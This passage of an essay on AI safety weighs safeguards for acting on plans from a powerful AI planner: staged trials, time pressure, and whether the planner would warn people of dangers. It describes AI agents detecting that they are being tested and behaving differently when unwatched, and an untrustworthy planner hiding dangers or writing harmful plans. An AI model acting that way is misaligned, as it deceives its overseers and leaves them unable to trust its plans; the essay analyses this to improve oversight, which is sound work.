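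Trials of plans that contain AI agents have another weakness, because AI models can sometimes detect that they are in a trial, and the vending experiments suggest that this may change what they do. An agent that behaved well in the first four stages because it expected someone to check might behave differently in the fifth.

Staging may fail most often because people are in a hurry. If a cure for cancer would save nine million lives a year and turned out to be safe, 45 million people would have died waiting for a five-year trial to finish. It would be reasonable to feel pressure to hurry, and a competitor might add to it. Yudkowsky estimates that people would have only three months to two years before somebody else destroyed the world, which leaves little time for trials. But stages can sometimes overlap. During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies began manufacturing vaccines before they had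 the trial results, and the first vaccines to complete large trials did so within a year. The companies still ran the trials, but risked money on doses they might have had to throw away. This works when preparing for the next stage is harmless, and it can't shorten the wait for a harm that takes ten years to appear.

### A planner that warns people

All these safeguards assume that the planner might not help people find what is wrong with its plan. A trustworthy planner would itself be a safeguard, because it would point out dangers the reviewer missed. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful plan depends on something only the AI has worked out. If so, the AI is also in the best position to notice what else the plan would do. A planner that understood the garage generator and cared about the person asking would have mentioned the bomb before handing over the design.

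Making a powerful plan safer to use takes more than honesty. Wentworth's system and the Scientist AI's predictor would both answer truthfully, but neither would warn people without being asked. The Scientist AI's guardrail makes up for this by querying the predictor about a harm its designers have specified. A planner that shared people's concerns could warn them about a harm nobody had specified, suggest a safer design, or advise them not to go ahead. It wouldn't have to give up any ability to do this, unlike a quantilizer or a short-list oracle, and a more capable planner would probably give better warnings.

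The value of a planner's warnings depends on how much people can trust the planner. Suppose one plan in ten contains a danger that the reviewer can't see, and a trustworthy planner reports 95% of these dangers and never raises a false alarm. If it gives no warning, the chance that the plan is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If there is a 10% chance that the planner is untrustworthy and hides every danger, the figure is about 1.6%, and with a 50% chance it is about 5.5%. These figures assume that an untrustworthy planner's plans are no worse than a trustworthy one's. If an untrustworthy planner deliberately writes harmful plans, a lack of warnings is much less reassuring.

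Imitating people won't necessarily produce a planner that gives warnings. In the example of the 100 inventors, it produced one that copied the careless inventor. Developers could reward a planner for pointing out dangers, but they would have to check that the dangers were real, and they would most need its help with the dangers they couldn't check. Debate has the same difficulty when a critic correctly identifies a flaw but can't show the judge why it is one.

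Even a planner that reports every danger it knows of may miss others. If a plan comes without a warning, the reviewer can't tell from the plan alone whether the planner looked and found no danger, didn't look, or found one and chose not to mention it.
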